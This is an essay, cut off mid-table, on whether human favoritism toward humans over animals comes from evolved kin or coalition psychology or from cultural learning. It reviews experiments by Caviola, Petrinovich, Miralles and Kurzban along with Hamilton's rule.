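# Evolved bias or learned belief: where human favoritism toward humans comes from, and whether it would survive reflection

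## What has to be explained, and the terms used to explain it

Most people put human beings ahead of other animals. People eat animals, experiment on them and own them, but would be horrified to see anyone do the same to a person. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether anything justifies this preference. Psychologists began studying it later and have focused more on where it comes from. Some researchers attribute it to mental dispositions that evolved by natural selection, others to beliefs that children pick up from adults. The origin of the preference may bear on whether it would last if people thought about it carefully and knew the facts.

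Speciesism means giving an individual's interests more or less weight because of its species. *Speciesism and Tribalism*, by the philosopher François Jaquet, gives the example of Kate, a cat who would benefit from a nap exactly as much as Hugh, a human, would benefit from a bath. If a bystander can arrange only one of the two and favors Hugh because he is human, the bystander is a speciesist. The comparison has to be between like interests, meaning interests whose satisfaction does each individual the same amount of good. Interrupting Kate's nap to save Hugh's life does not show speciesism, because far more is at stake for Hugh.

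Not everyone uses the word neutrally. Peter Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* made it widely known, described speciesism as a prejudice. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Speciesism* (2014) objects that this makes speciesism wrong by definition, so nobody could argue that it is justified. Horta's *What Is Speciesism?* (2010) includes the word "unjustified" in its definition. The neutral sense is better for an inquiry into causes, and defenders of the preference can accept it. Some do, such as the philosopher Carl Cohen, whom Jaquet quotes as calling speciesism "essential to right conduct".

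The preference can also vary in strength. Set the weight of Hugh's interest at 1 and let *w* be the weight that the bystander gives to Kate's like interest. Species makes no difference if *w* is 1, and the cat's interest counts for nothing if *w* is 0. The species discount is 1 − *w*, the fraction by which the bystander reduces the weight of the animal's interest. At *w* = 0.2 the discount is 80 percent, and a bystander who adds interests together would give five cats' naps the same total weight as one human's bath.

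People's choices rarely let us measure *w* precisely. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) describes a study in which 140 people divided $100 between a charity for humans and a charity for animals, both presented as equally effective at reducing suffering. On average they gave $68 to the humans and $32 to the animals. This shows that they favored humans but very little about how strongly, since anyone who simply multiplied the animals' suffering by a *w* below 1 would have given all the money to the humans. In *Children Prioritize Humans over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (Wilks, Caviola and colleagues, 2021), 61 percent of the adults would save one human over 100 dogs. Taken literally, that choice implies a *w* below 0.01 for a dog's life, or a discount of more than 99 percent. But a human may lose more by dying than a dog does, in which case the two lives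 are not like interests and part of that discount isn't a species discount.

### Capacity, species and usefulness

A person who pulls Hugh out of a burning house and leaves Kate behind might do so because Hugh can plan, talk, grieve, and tell right from wrong. This is favoritism toward mental capacity, and a chimpanzee with the same abilities would have the same claim to be rescued. Or the rescuer might save Hugh simply because he is human, whatever his abilities. Only this second motive is speciesism in the strict sense.

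People can also favor humans because animals are useful to them. They eat pigs and wear cows, so it's convenient to believe that pigs and cows matter little. Jaquet made this case in an earlier article, *A debunking argument against speciesism* (2019). Most meat-eaters think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily yet regularly cause such harm, and Jaquet argues that a low opinion of animals relieves the discomfort. Research by Wilks and colleagues offers a rough test. When they replaced the 100 dogs with 100 pigs, the share of adults who saved the one human rose from 61 percent to over 77 percent. Neither animal is human, and the two have roughly comparable intelligence, according to the Association for Psychological Science's account of the research, so neither factor explains the gap. An obvious possible explanation is that Americans eat pigs and live with dogs.

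Some philosophers think that mental capacity explains nearly all of people's favoritism toward humans. Shelly Kagan points out that Superman isn't human, yet hardly anyone watching him die would think his death mattered less for that reason. Kagan argues that people are "modal personists", meaning that they give full weight to anyone who is rational and self-aware or who *could have been*. That includes a human whose brain was damaged before birth but not a cow. Stijn Bruers has developed the related idea that people use species as a quick stand-in for mental capacity, much as an airline uses a pilot's age to stand in for eyesight.

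Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, answers Bruers with a thought experiment about glasses that make every rational, self-aware being appear to glow, and that are more accurate than a guess from species. People who cared about species only as a stand-in for rationality and self-awareness would buy the glasses, and would then start treating humans who don't glow the way they now treat livestock. It's hard to believe that many people would do this. That prediction seems right, but it is still a guess about other people's behavior, and psychologists have come closer to testing the question directly.

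### The *Humans first* experiments

Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, recruited 2,217 Americans online for six studies and kept 1,919 after attention and comprehension checks. The basic method was to hold the human's and the animal's mental capacity equal, or give the animal more, and see whether people still chose the human.

In the opening study, participants read about chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans at two levels of ability. Those at the lower level had no self-awareness and could not plan, while those at the higher level had some language, a basic sense of right and wrong, and feelings such as grief and guilt. Participants read that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had exactly the same capacities, and that all of them could suffer equally. In the scenario, two individuals then caught a lethal disease, and there was only enough medicine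 for one. The researchers excluded participants who still rated the chimpanzee as mentally inferior to the human at the same level. A companion study used technologically enhanced chimpanzees, some of them cleverer than any ordinary person.

| Who has more mental capacity | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Realistic range (250 people)* | | | |
| Human | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
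| Equal, both higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Equal, both lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| *Up to above-human range (253 people)* | | | |
| Human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Equal | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

The rows with equal capacity matter most because species is the only stated difference. In those rows, between 70 and 78 percent of participants chose the human. Capacity also had a large effect. In the second study, the share choosing the human fell by more than 30 points, to 53.3 percent, as the advantage passed from the human to the chimpanzee. That final figure is not statistically distinguishable from half, although the average rating still leaned toward the human. Participants also applied the capacity test unevenly. In the realistic study, 48.0 percent favored the more capable individual when choosing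 between two chimpanzees, compared with 32.4 percent when choosing between two humans. Caviola and colleagues note that this unevenness could itself count as speciesist.

Capacity could still explain the favoritism if people grant an impaired human full status because *typical* humans reason and plan, whatever the individual can do. To test this, the researchers invented an alien species, the Atlans, and told some participants that typical Atlans have human-level minds and others that typical Atlans have minds like a monkey's. If the typical level mattered, fewer participants in the first group should have favored humans over Atlans. The difference was not significant: 55.1 percent favored humans in the first group and 60.2 percent in the second.

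Jaquet overstates the Atlan result by treating it as a refutation of Kagan, whose view predicts that people would toss a coin between a human and an equally intelligent alien. The 55.1 percent who favored the human is not significantly more than half, and 36.4 percent did choose the coin. A fair reading is that a large minority respond roughly as Kagan says everyone does, and a somewhat larger group doesn't. Against monkeys, 85.3 percent favored the human, far more than against Atlans with monkey-like minds. A follow-up found a similar gap for harm, with 57 percent willing to harm a monkey to help a human and 35.1 percent willing to harm an Atlan. So there may be a bias against animals separate from the bias for humans, though Caviola and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory.

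Capacity to suffer doesn't fully explain the favoritism either. Kahane and Caviola report a study of 203 people, some of whom judged whether it was right to kill 10 puppies to save 100 puppies. The others judged whether it was right to kill 10 patients in a persistent vegetative state to save 100 such patients, all of whom had permanently lost the ability to feel anything. Participants judged killing the patients to be more wrong, even though they agreed that the puppies could suffer more.

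The remaining experiments varied whether the rescuer was a human or a chimpanzee. If loyalty to one's own kind justifies favoring humans, then a chimpanzee may also put chimpanzees first, just as a parent may put their own child first. A belief that humans are simply worth more would instead require the chimpanzee to save the human. With mental abilities held comparable, 79 percent of participants said that a human rescuer should feed trapped humans before trapped chimpanzees, and 60 percent said that a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees first. Most people therefore accepted a principle of loyalty, but they applied it more firmly to humans than to chimpanzees. Some additional belief in human superiority would explain the difference.

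These findings come only from Americans giving opinions online, often about creatures that don't exist. People elsewhere also favor humans. Wilks and colleagues cite a worldwide study of dilemmas about self-driving cars in which sparing humans over animals was one of the two strongest preferences, though that study did not equalize mental capacity. A choice between two lives also shows only which life a person values more, not by how much. Someone who values the chimpanzee's life at 0.99 of the human's and someone who values it at 0.01 would both give the medicine to the human. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a species discount exists but weak evidence of its size. *Becoming speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes from the wider literature that people reason from both species identity and mental capacity.

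### Adaptation, by-product and cultural learning

We therefore need to explain the part of the preference that remains when capacity is equal. Caviola and colleagues suggest that it extends the common human tendency to favor one's own group, but they say this is speculation. Their experiments show which factors people weigh when they choose, but were not designed to show how people came to weigh those factors.

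An *adaptation* is a trait that spread through natural selection because it helped its bearers survive and reproduce. Favoring humans would be an adaptation if ancestors who put humans first left more descendants because they did so. A *by-product* is a trait that selection did not favor but that comes with one it did. Moral judgment itself may be an example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*. Selection may have produced general intelligence, and intelligent creatures then began to judge right and wrong without further selection for doing so. Favoring humans might likewise be a by-product of a disposition to look after relatives or allies, if that disposition extends to any human when the choice is between a human and a pig.

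*Cultural learning* is acquiring beliefs and habits from other people through instruction, imitation or participation. For example, a child who eats bacon before knowing what a pig is has learned something about the status of pigs. The encyclopedia's article also describes a mixed case, in which an evolved tendency to favor kin may have helped shape "family first" norms that each generation then learns from the last. A belief in human priority could have arisen the same way, so evidence that children learn it would not rule out an evolved disposition that helped shape it.

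Whether a trait evolved or was learned does not settle whether it can change. Psychologists early in the twentieth century assumed that it did, and critics objected. *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts that in 1919 Knight Dunlap complained of a writer who had posited an instinct for pugnacity and concluded that there would always be war. William James credited humans with some forty instincts but thought that most of them serve to start habits and then fade. Stotz and Griffiths's *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature* goes further and identifies human nature with the plastic process of development instead of a fixed inner essence. Selection can even favor flexibility itself. In adaptive plasticity, an organism has evolved to develop differently in response to cues in its surroundings, as skin darkens in strong sun.

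A learned trait can also be hard to change. Nobody is born with a Glasgow accent, but few adults who have one could lose it by deciding to. Luther Lee Bernard observed in 1921 that his colleagues called any fixed pattern of action an instinct, "whether it is acquired or inherited", which implies that acquired patterns can be fixed too. Kahane and Caviola infer from the late development of strong human favoritism that it should be open to social influence. That is plausible for children who have not yet formed the belief, but late development is weaker evidence that social influence would change a fifty-year-old who has acted on the belief at every meal.

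### Why origins might matter

Idealization means asking what a person would value if they were better informed, more consistent and able to reflect fully. Someone who gives pigs less weight because they believe pigs barely feel pain would presumably give them more on learning otherwise, but a person who favors humans the way a parent favors a child might learn every relevant fact and still favor them. Caviola and colleagues suspect that most people who treat humans as superior in an absolute sense would not endorse the attitude once someone pointed it out to them, but did not test this.

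Knowing where the preference comes from might discredit it, if the process that produced it has no connection with moral truth. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Even if the origin has no bearing on whether the preference is justified, knowing it might help predict which parts of the preference rest on correctable beliefs. Theories of idealization disagree about how much of their existing character people keep when they reflect, and that affects the prediction.

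There are four main accounts of where the preference came from. According to the kin account, natural selection favored care for relatives under Hamilton's rule, and that care extended to other humans. On the coalition account, people side with humans against animals as they side with a team or a nation. On the cooperation account, morality developed among individuals who could return favors and keep agreements, and it left animals out because they could do neither with humans. According to the cultural account, children learn to rank humans first from societies that already eat, own and use animals.

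## The kin account: preferring humans as an extension of favoring relatives

Most people, like many other animals, look after their relatives before strangers. According to the kin account, favoritism toward humans is a wider form of this tendency. A mother puts her son before her cousin and her cousin before a stranger, and on this view she puts the stranger before a pig for much the same reason. The best-known experimental support comes from the psychologist Lewis Petrinovich, whose questionnaires pitted species and kinship against other moral considerations.

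### Petrinovich's dilemmas

In *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993) gave university students two kinds of life-and-death dilemmas. The materials for MIT OpenCourseWare's graduate course *Evolutionary Psychology* (1999) include an example of each. In the first, a trolley with failed brakes is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, five ordinary adults and a collie have survived a shipwreck, but their lifeboat can hold only five of the six. The student can throw the dog overboard, have the humans draw lots, or have all six draw lots.

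The researchers then varied who would die. Some versions set one human against five gorillas, or the student's brother against five strangers. Others contrasted innocent bystanders with railroad employees repairing the track, with Nazis, or with a famous scientist working on a cure for cancer. The researchers compared the answers to rank these considerations by how much each swayed people.

Species, Nazism and "inclusive fitness" had the strongest influence on the students' choices. In biology, inclusive fitness means success in passing on one's genes, including the copies that relatives pass on because of one's help. In the dilemmas, it meant how close the potential victims were to the student. The number of lives had less influence, as did the "social contract", meaning whether the victims had taken on a role that put them on the track. Whether an animal belonged to an endangered species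 had only a weak influence.

O'Neill and Petrinovich gave similar dilemmas to students at National Taiwan University in *A preliminary cross-cultural study of moral intuitions* (1998). More than half of the students belonged to an Eastern religion, yet they answered much as several American samples had. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, species was the most important factor across three American groups and the Taiwanese one, followed by inclusive fitness. The groups disagreed about issues such as abortion, capital punishment and medical experimentation, but these disagreements were unrelated to their answers to the dilemmas. O'Neill and Petrinovich took these results as evidence of an evolved human nature, with tendencies that would have helped our ancestors reproduce.

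In *Darwinian Dominion* (1999), Petrinovich went on to defend favoring humans as a moral position. He grants that other animals can think, suffer and have needs, but argues that humans are unique because they have a set of cognitive abilities that develop out of emotional attachments, and that human interests should take priority over the *comparable* interests of other species. He thus openly endorses speciesism in the neutral sense. The book discusses meat-eating, animal research, zoos and pets.

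The experiments are weaker evidence about kinship than the label "inclusive fitness" suggests. That category included friends and members of the student's social group as well as blood relatives, so loyalty to companions could have produced much of the effect. The species category has a similar problem, because a gorilla or a collie differs from an ordinary adult in mental capacity as well as in species. The *Humans first* experiments suggest that people put humans first partly because they believe humans have greater mental capacity. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, also found that people's answers depended strongly on whether identical outcomes were described to them as killing or as saving.

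The Taiwanese result counts against explanations specific to American culture. But people in Taiwan also farm and eat pigs, so students in both places may still have learned to put humans first. The result also doesn't settle whether selection for helping relatives could produce a preference for *all* humans, most of whom aren't relatives in any ordinary sense.

### Hamilton's rule and the random stranger

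In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favors helping others at a cost to oneself. Help evolves when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the recipient gains and *r* is how closely the two are related. Both *b* and *c* are changes in reproductive success, so the rule is about consequences and has nothing to do with motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such help biological altruism, to distinguish it from psychological altruism, which is caring about others for their own sake. Selection for helping relatives is one process that could have produced both.

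Full siblings have a relatedness (*r*) of 1/2 and first cousins 1/8. Nowak and colleagues (2010), critics of the theory, give the standard illustration in *The evolution of eusociality*. Selection favors helping a brother or sister if the recipient gains more than twice what the helper loses, and a first cousin if the recipient gains more than eight times as much. Birch and Okasha (2015) repeat the story that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane offered to lay down his life for "two brothers or eight cousins". Each further degree of cousinhood divides *r* by four. For a seventh cousin it is 1/32,768, so a gene that led its carriers to give up one offspring to help a seventh cousin would spread only if each recipient gained more than 32,768 offspring.

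It might seem that strangers should qualify anyway, because all humans share nearly all of their DNA. If *r* between any two people were 0.99, selection would favor helping anybody who gained slightly more than the helper lost. Richard Dawkins included this argument among the errors in "Twelve misunderstandings of kin selection" (1979). What matters is how much *more* likely the recipient is than an average member of the population to carry the same gene variant as the helper. If *s* is the recipient's chance of carrying it and *p* is the average chance, then

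*r* = (*s* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose 99 percent of people carry a variant and, for simplicity, each person has one copy of the gene. A carrier's sibling inherits the same copy half the time and otherwise has a 99 percent chance of carrying the variant, so *s* is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.995. Subtracting 0.99 leaves 0.005, and dividing by 0.01 gives 1/2, the usual figure for siblings.

| Recipient | Chance of carrying the variant | Relatedness (*r*) | Benefit needed if help costs 1 |
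|---|---|---|---|
| Full sibling | 99.5% | 1/2 | More than 2 |
| First cousin | 99.125% | 1/8 | More than 8 |
| Seventh cousin | Just over 99% | 1/32,768 | More than 32,768 |
| Random stranger | 99% | 0 | No benefit is enough |

To see why the average has to be subtracted, suppose the variant makes its carriers help everyone they meet. The 1 percent who lack it receive as much help as anyone else without the burden of giving any, so they leave more offspring and the variant becomes rarer. Help directed at siblings does better because a carrier's siblings are more likely than other people to carry the variant.

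Under the rule, a pig fares no worse than the stranger. Pigs don't breed with humans, so helping one doesn't make any gene variant more common among humans, and selection never favors making a sacrifice to do it. (A stranger might return the favor, but that belongs to the cooperation account.) Taken literally, the theory predicts a steep drop in concern between a brother and a stranger and no further drop between a stranger and a pig. But Petrinovich's students reacted most strongly to species, the contrast for which the theory predicts no difference.

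The kin account might explain some favoritism toward neighbors, since early humans lived in small groups where an ordinary neighbor was often a distant relative. But the average in the formula is the average among those whose genes are in competition, so if neighbors mostly compete with one another for food and mates, their extra relatedness cancels out. Either way, relatedness among neighbors would give people no reason to favor humans from elsewhere.

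### A version based on resemblance

A better version of the kin account treats favoring humans as a by-product of favoring kin. Animals can't inspect each other's genes, so they have to recognize relatives by cues, which can mislead them. Cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs in the nests of other birds, which then raise the cuckoo chicks as their own. Perhaps human care for relatives misfires similarly, and anything that looks or sounds human sets it off to some degree. Strangers would then benefit even though helping them did nothing for the helper's genes, and pigs would benefit less because they look less human.

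Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, propose a mechanism of this kind. They suggest that "anthropomorphic stimuli", outward features that seem to match human ones, trigger responses in people that normally operate between humans. They compare this with mammals and birds that adopt the young of other species, usually fairly close relatives of their own.

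Favoring human features is hard to explain as *kin* detection. Nearly everyone an early human met had a human face and walked upright, so those features couldn't have distinguished a sister from a stranger. A useful detector would have to rely on differences among humans, such as who grew up in the same household. That cue does misfire, but its errors wouldn't explain a preference for humans in general, because it would extend family feeling to a household dog sooner than to a human on another continent.

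Parental care may be less selective. A bird can get by with feeding whatever is in its nest because the chick there is usually its own, and human parents may similarly respond to anything with the features of a baby. This is probably the most promising form of the kin account. But it predicts tenderness toward babies and baby-like animals, and doesn't clearly explain why anyone would prefer a middle-aged stranger to a puppy.

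### How empathy changes with evolutionary distance

If resemblance to humans drives concern, people should generally care more about species that are more closely related to humans, since close relatives tend to share more visible features. Miralles and colleagues tested this with photographs of 47 animal species (including humans), four plants and a fungus. Each participant saw 22 pairs of photographs, with no other information. Some had to choose the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand, and the rest had to choose which one they would spare first if both were in danger of death.

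To limit other influences, the researchers left out domestic species, which people have bred to suit human tastes, and avoided media favorites where they could, using a beluga whale instead of a bottlenose dolphin. All the photographs showed adults, since young mammals attract extra empathy. Of the 3,509 people who took part in late 2018, the researchers included in their analysis 2,347 adult Europeans who had answered consistently when some pairs were repeated.

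A species' score was the share of its appearances in which people chose it. Empathy scores ran from 0.12 to 0.91 and were lower for species whose lineages split from the human one longer ago. The split was 6.7 million years ago for chimpanzees and about 1.5 billion years ago for plants. The decline stopped at around 611 million years (95 percent confidence interval 518 to 703 million), roughly where the sample passes from jawed vertebrates to lampreys and more distant species. Compassion scores, from the question about sparing lives, ran from 0.08 to 0.79, fell more slowly, and leveled off at about 565 million years. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87, so people mostly chose to spare the organisms they felt they understood.

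Some species didn't fit the pattern. People spared the tick far less often than its empathy score would predict, which isn't surprising for a parasite. But they were unusually willing to spare the great white shark, so danger to humans can't be the whole explanation. The oak did much better than other plants. Miralles and colleagues point out that the shark and the oak are both large, and earlier research had found that people prefer larger vertebrates.

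A more telling exception is animals that are more closely related to humans than they look. Tunicates, which are soft, bag-like sea creatures, are closer to us than insects or snails are, and so are starfish and their relatives. But these animals have no obvious head or tail end, and they received empathy scores as low as those of plants and other organisms without heads. As the resemblance version predicts, people seem to respond to appearance, with ancestry mattering only because closer relatives usually look more like us. This is further evidence against a literal kin account.

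The survey is less helpful in explaining why people draw a moral line between humans and all other species. Miralles and colleagues found differences of degree, with no break at that line. Humans were among the 52 species, and no species had a compassion score above 0.79, so when a human appeared beside a randomly chosen organism, participants spared the other organism at least a fifth of the time. By contrast, a large majority in one of the *Humans first* studies favored a human over a monkey, a close relative of ours. People who volunteer for a wildlife survey may be unusually fond of wildlife, and the questions weren't the same. Still, if compassion declined smoothly with relatedness, monkeys should come close behind humans, and in direct choices they usually don't.

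### Other explanations of the gradient

Perceived sentience is probably the strongest alternative explanation. A chimpanzee almost certainly has a richer emotional life than a tick, and an oak probably has none. Even someone with no bias toward relatives or lookalikes would say that chimpanzees' emotions are easier to understand, and would save the chimpanzee first. The survey did not measure how much participants thought each species could feel, so it can't separate this judgment from a bias toward human-like bodies. The exceptions don't distinguish the two explanations either, because an animal without a visible head may seem both unlike a human and unlikely to feel anything.

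Familiarity could also produce much of the pattern. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, gives biology a large role but notes that pets, children's stories and media images mostly feature mammals, while other animals are less visible or appear as threats. Leaving out domestic species only partly controls for familiarity, since most Europeans have seen much more of gorillas than of lampreys. Ragusa also reports that people often feel more compassion after learning about the intelligence of octopuses or the parental care of fish, although this doesn't change how closely related the animals are to us or what they look like.

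Attitudes toward domestic animals and pests fit the gradient badly. Dogs and pigs are equally distant from humans, yet more adults in the study by Wilks and Caviola chose one human over 100 pigs than over 100 dogs. Mice are more closely related to humans than dogs are, yet people poison mice and keep dogs as pets. How people use and live with an animal can evidently matter more than how closely related it is to them. Wilks and Caviola also found a much weaker preference for humans in children than in adults, which poses a problem for any account that treats the preference as an early-developing instinct.

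Even the part of the gradient that does reflect a response to human-like features need not come from kin selection. Miralles and colleagues think that empathy evolved because it helped individuals coordinate and cooperate, and they suggest that it may also have helped early humans read the moods of wild animals. Jaquet takes similar earlier findings, in which people felt more empathy for abused animals that were closer to humans, as evidence of group-based favoritism. The gradient fits all these explanations about equally well. And because the participants were all Europeans, Miralles and colleagues say that researchers would need to study hunter-gatherers or pastoralists before generalizing to humanity.

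### Would a biological bond justify the preference?

Petrinovich hoped to defend human priority as well as explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that one cannot simply infer whether a moral belief is correct from an evolutionary explanation of it. In "The Origin of Speciesism" (1996), the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks deny that a biological bond among humans would justify their favoring one another.

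Defenders can answer by pointing to families, since few people object when a parent puts their own child first. The philosopher Gerald Paske wrote that "family members have claims on one another that others do not". He extended the point to the human family, so long as favoring its members doesn't violate anyone else's rights. Eva Feder Kittay and Roger Wertheimer have drawn similar comparisons.

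*Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism*, a philosophical manuscript, develops the best version of this argument before rejecting it. By one estimate, the most distantly related people alive are fiftieth cousins, still far closer to each other than to any animal. If shared ancestry creates moral reasons, every human has a stronger reason of this kind to help any other human than to help any animal. The argument also covers people with severe cognitive disabilities, because they are related to the rest of humanity just as everyone else is. Defenses of favoring humans based on rationality or language tend to leave them out.

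The manuscript then describes two imaginary visitors. One is a seventh cousin you didn't know about, who has fallen into financial trouble through no fault of his own and needs a large loan. The other has the same need and a similar life, but scientists made him from nonliving material, and he grew up with adoptive parents who didn't know this. He is an ordinary human in body and mind, but he has no ancestors. According to the manuscript, you have equally strong reasons to help each of them, which seems right. If so, being someone's seventh cousin adds almost nothing to your reasons to help them. Since shared ancestry surely can't matter more as it becomes more distant, being someone's fiftieth cousin adds almost nothing either.

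If all life on Earth has a single origin, you are more closely related to a mushroom than to the second visitor. Hardly anyone would conclude that the mushroom has the stronger claim. The resemblance version of the kin account can explain this reaction, because the visitor looks and talks like a human. But a defender who relies on resemblance no longer holds that ancestry itself justifies the preference.

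A long-lost brother is a harder case, because most people would feel they owed him more than a stranger even if they had never met him. The manuscript argues that there are good reasons to keep a social norm of favoring close relatives, since people benefit greatly from having a few others who care about them a lot. It argues that a norm of slightly favoring seventh cousins probably would not do enough good to make up for neglecting needier people, though it acknowledges that this is partly an empirical question. Even if this argument fails and brotherhood matters in its own right, the importance of kinship could fade long before it reached a seventh cousin.

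Defenders could instead say that the comparison with families rests on a shared life and mutual commitment rather than ancestry, since parents owe as much to an adopted child as to a biological one. Petrinovich's emphasis on emotional attachment fits this reading. But these attachments don't follow the species boundary. Many people are devoted to a dog and have no relationship with most of the eight billion humans alive. To justify favoring every human over every animal, the bond would have to hold between people who have never met, and the most natural candidate is membership in the same group.

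## The coalition account: humans as the in-group, animals as the out-group

According to the coalition account, people favor humans over animals much as sports fans want their team to win even if they have never met anyone on it. People sort individuals into "us" (the in-group) and "them" (the out-group) and favor "us". When the alternative is an animal, every human counts as one of us. This account has far more experimental evidence than the kin account, but nearly all of it is about how people treat other people.

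### What coalitional psychology is for

*Groups in Mind* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2010) defines a coalition as individuals who coordinate to reach a common goal and share what they gain. Two friends who hunt together form a coalition, and so does an army. Tooby and Cosmides argue that natural selection gave humans specialized mental mechanisms for living in coalitions, because people without allies lost food, territory and sometimes their lives to people with allies. They note that in some small-scale societies a third of adult men reportedly die violently.

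Coalitions can't evolve unless their members solve two problems, free riding and coordination. A man who eats the meat but skips the hunt does better than the hunters, so selection would work against hunting together unless the hunters notice him and cut his share. Coordination is a problem because ten people who would all gain from driving off a rival band gain nothing if each waits for the others to move. Tooby and Cosmides think shared experience helps people coordinate, since those who witness the same outrage and see each other's anger can tell that the others are ready to act.

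People also need to know who sides with whom and how strong each side is. It helps to think of a group as a single agent with intentions and a reputation, which Tooby and Cosmides call "a useful delusion". A person who thinks this way can be angry at a group, and so at members who never did anything to them.

Alliances are hard to see because people seldom do things that reveal their loyalties, such as taking sides in a fight. A good alliance detector would register these acts and track observable features that go along with them. *Can race be erased?* (Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides, 2001) gives dress, dialect, gait, family resemblance and badges as examples. These features matter only because they help predict who sides with whom, and since alliances shift, the detector should stop relying on a feature once it no longer does so.

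### Favoring a group that means nothing

People need little reason to favor a group. Tajfel, Billig and Bundy (1971) put people into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two abstract painters they supposedly preferred. Each participant then divided money between anonymous others, knowing only which group each one belonged to. Participants favored their own group, and would even accept less for it to keep it further ahead. Someone might choose 11 points for their own group and 9 for the other when they could have had 12 and 11. Widening the gap had the clearest effect on how participants divided the money, while the two groups' combined earnings had no significant effect.

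Participants favored their own group even when Billig and Tajfel (1973) openly assigned groups at random. This ruled out the possibility that people grouped by their taste in painters were just favoring others like themselves. The randomly grouped participants also discriminated considerably more than people who were similar to some of the recipients but had not been told about any groups. These results are evidence against the idea that favoritism depends on resemblance, although sharing a taste in art is very different from looking alike. Participants also cared about fairness, so they gave their own group more without giving it everything.

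*Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) reviewed the experiments of this kind since 1970. According to FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect*, which summarizes the review's findings, the bias grows when people think they chose their group or that its members share a common fate, and when researchers prompt them to think about loyalty or competition. It shrinks when researchers emphasize equality. *Anticipation of future cooperation eliminates minimal ingroup bias in children and adults* (Misch, Paulus and Dunham, 2021) found that the bias disappeared when participants expected to cooperate later. So people may favor even a random group partly because they expect to work with its members.

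Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, argues that rich social learning can't explain the bias, which appears early in childhood. Nobody could have taught participants to favor a group the experimenter had just invented, but participants could have learned a general rule about standing by one's group. Tajfel and his coauthors discussed their own results in terms of a norm prevalent in some societies.

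### When teams matter more than race

The minimal-group experiments show that people readily favor groups, but not that they have an alliance detector. The best evidence for a detector comes from research on race. By 2001, psychologists had found that people register the race, sex and age of everyone they meet, and nobody had found a way to make them stop registering race. Kurzban and colleagues thought race differed from sex and age because ancestral humans traveled on foot and almost never met anyone from a distant population, so selection could not have favored a mechanism for noticing it. They proposed that people notice race because it predicts alliances in a divided society. If so, people should notice race less when it no longer predicts alliances.

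To test this, they used the memory-confusion method, which reveals how people sort others without asking them. Students looked at photographs of eight young men, four black and four white, who supposedly belonged to two basketball teams that had been in a fight the previous season. Each team had two black and two white players. The photographs appeared one at a time, each with a sentence from a heated argument, such as "you were the ones that started the fight". Each man had three sentences, and each sentence stayed on the screen for 8.5 seconds. The researchers told the students only to form an impression of the men. After a one-minute distraction, the students saw all eight faces at once and were given an unexpected task, matching each of the 24 sentences to its speaker.

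Everyone makes many mistakes on this test. The researchers were interested in them because people tend to mix up individuals they have put in the same mental category. Someone who has sorted the men by race will often credit one black player's sentence to another black player, and someone who has sorted them by team will confuse teammates.

The scoring needs a correction, because only one other man shares both the speaker's team and his race. Two men share his team but not his race, two share his race but not his team, and two share neither. Kurzban and colleagues therefore halved the number of mistakes in each of the categories with two men. Suppose a student makes these 17 mistakes:

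| The student picked a man with | Mistakes | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| The same team and the same race | 3 | 3 |
| The same team and a different race | 4 | 2 |
| A different team and the same race | 6 | 3 |
| A different team and a different race | 4 | 2 |

After the correction, 6 mistakes are within the same race and 4 are across races, so the student's race score is 2. There are 5 within the same team and 5 across teams, so the team score is 0. This student sorted the men by race and ignored the teams. The researchers then converted all the students' scores into an effect size, *r*, which is near 0 if people don't sort by a category and approaches 1 if they sort by it very consistently.

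When all the men wore the same color, so that only their words revealed their teams, students sorted more by race (0.67) than by team (0.31). When each team had its own shirt color, students who had seen the teams for less than four minutes sorted more by team (0.79) than by race (0.49). In a repeat with new photographs, sorting by race was no longer statistically detectable.

The researchers also tested whether tracking teams had simply left the students no attention for race. They ran the experiment with men and women on each team instead of black and white men. Students sorted strongly by both sex and team, so they had attention to spare.

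### Later tests of the race result

The effect is real but probably smaller than the original numbers suggest. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the experiment online with 463 Americans after publicly registering their plan. Adding shirt colors reduced sorting by race but did not come close to eliminating it. The reduction was barely statistically significant, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were only 1.82 times as likely if there was a reduction as if there was none. An earlier attempt by other psychologists had found only a nonsignificant trend.

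The design also had a flaw that went unnoticed through more than a thousand citations, as Pietraszewski (2021) points out in *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct*. The teams were racially mixed in both versions of the experiment, and the argument showed who was on which side. Only the shirts differed between versions, so the experiment never compared how people sorted others with and without teams. The correction for mistakes was also biased.

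Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students and a better correction. The faces and shirt colors stayed the same, but in the baseline version the men's statements gave no hint of teams, and students ignored shirt color. Adding teams reduced sorting by race substantially and sorting by sex much less.

| Experiment | What the researchers added | Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
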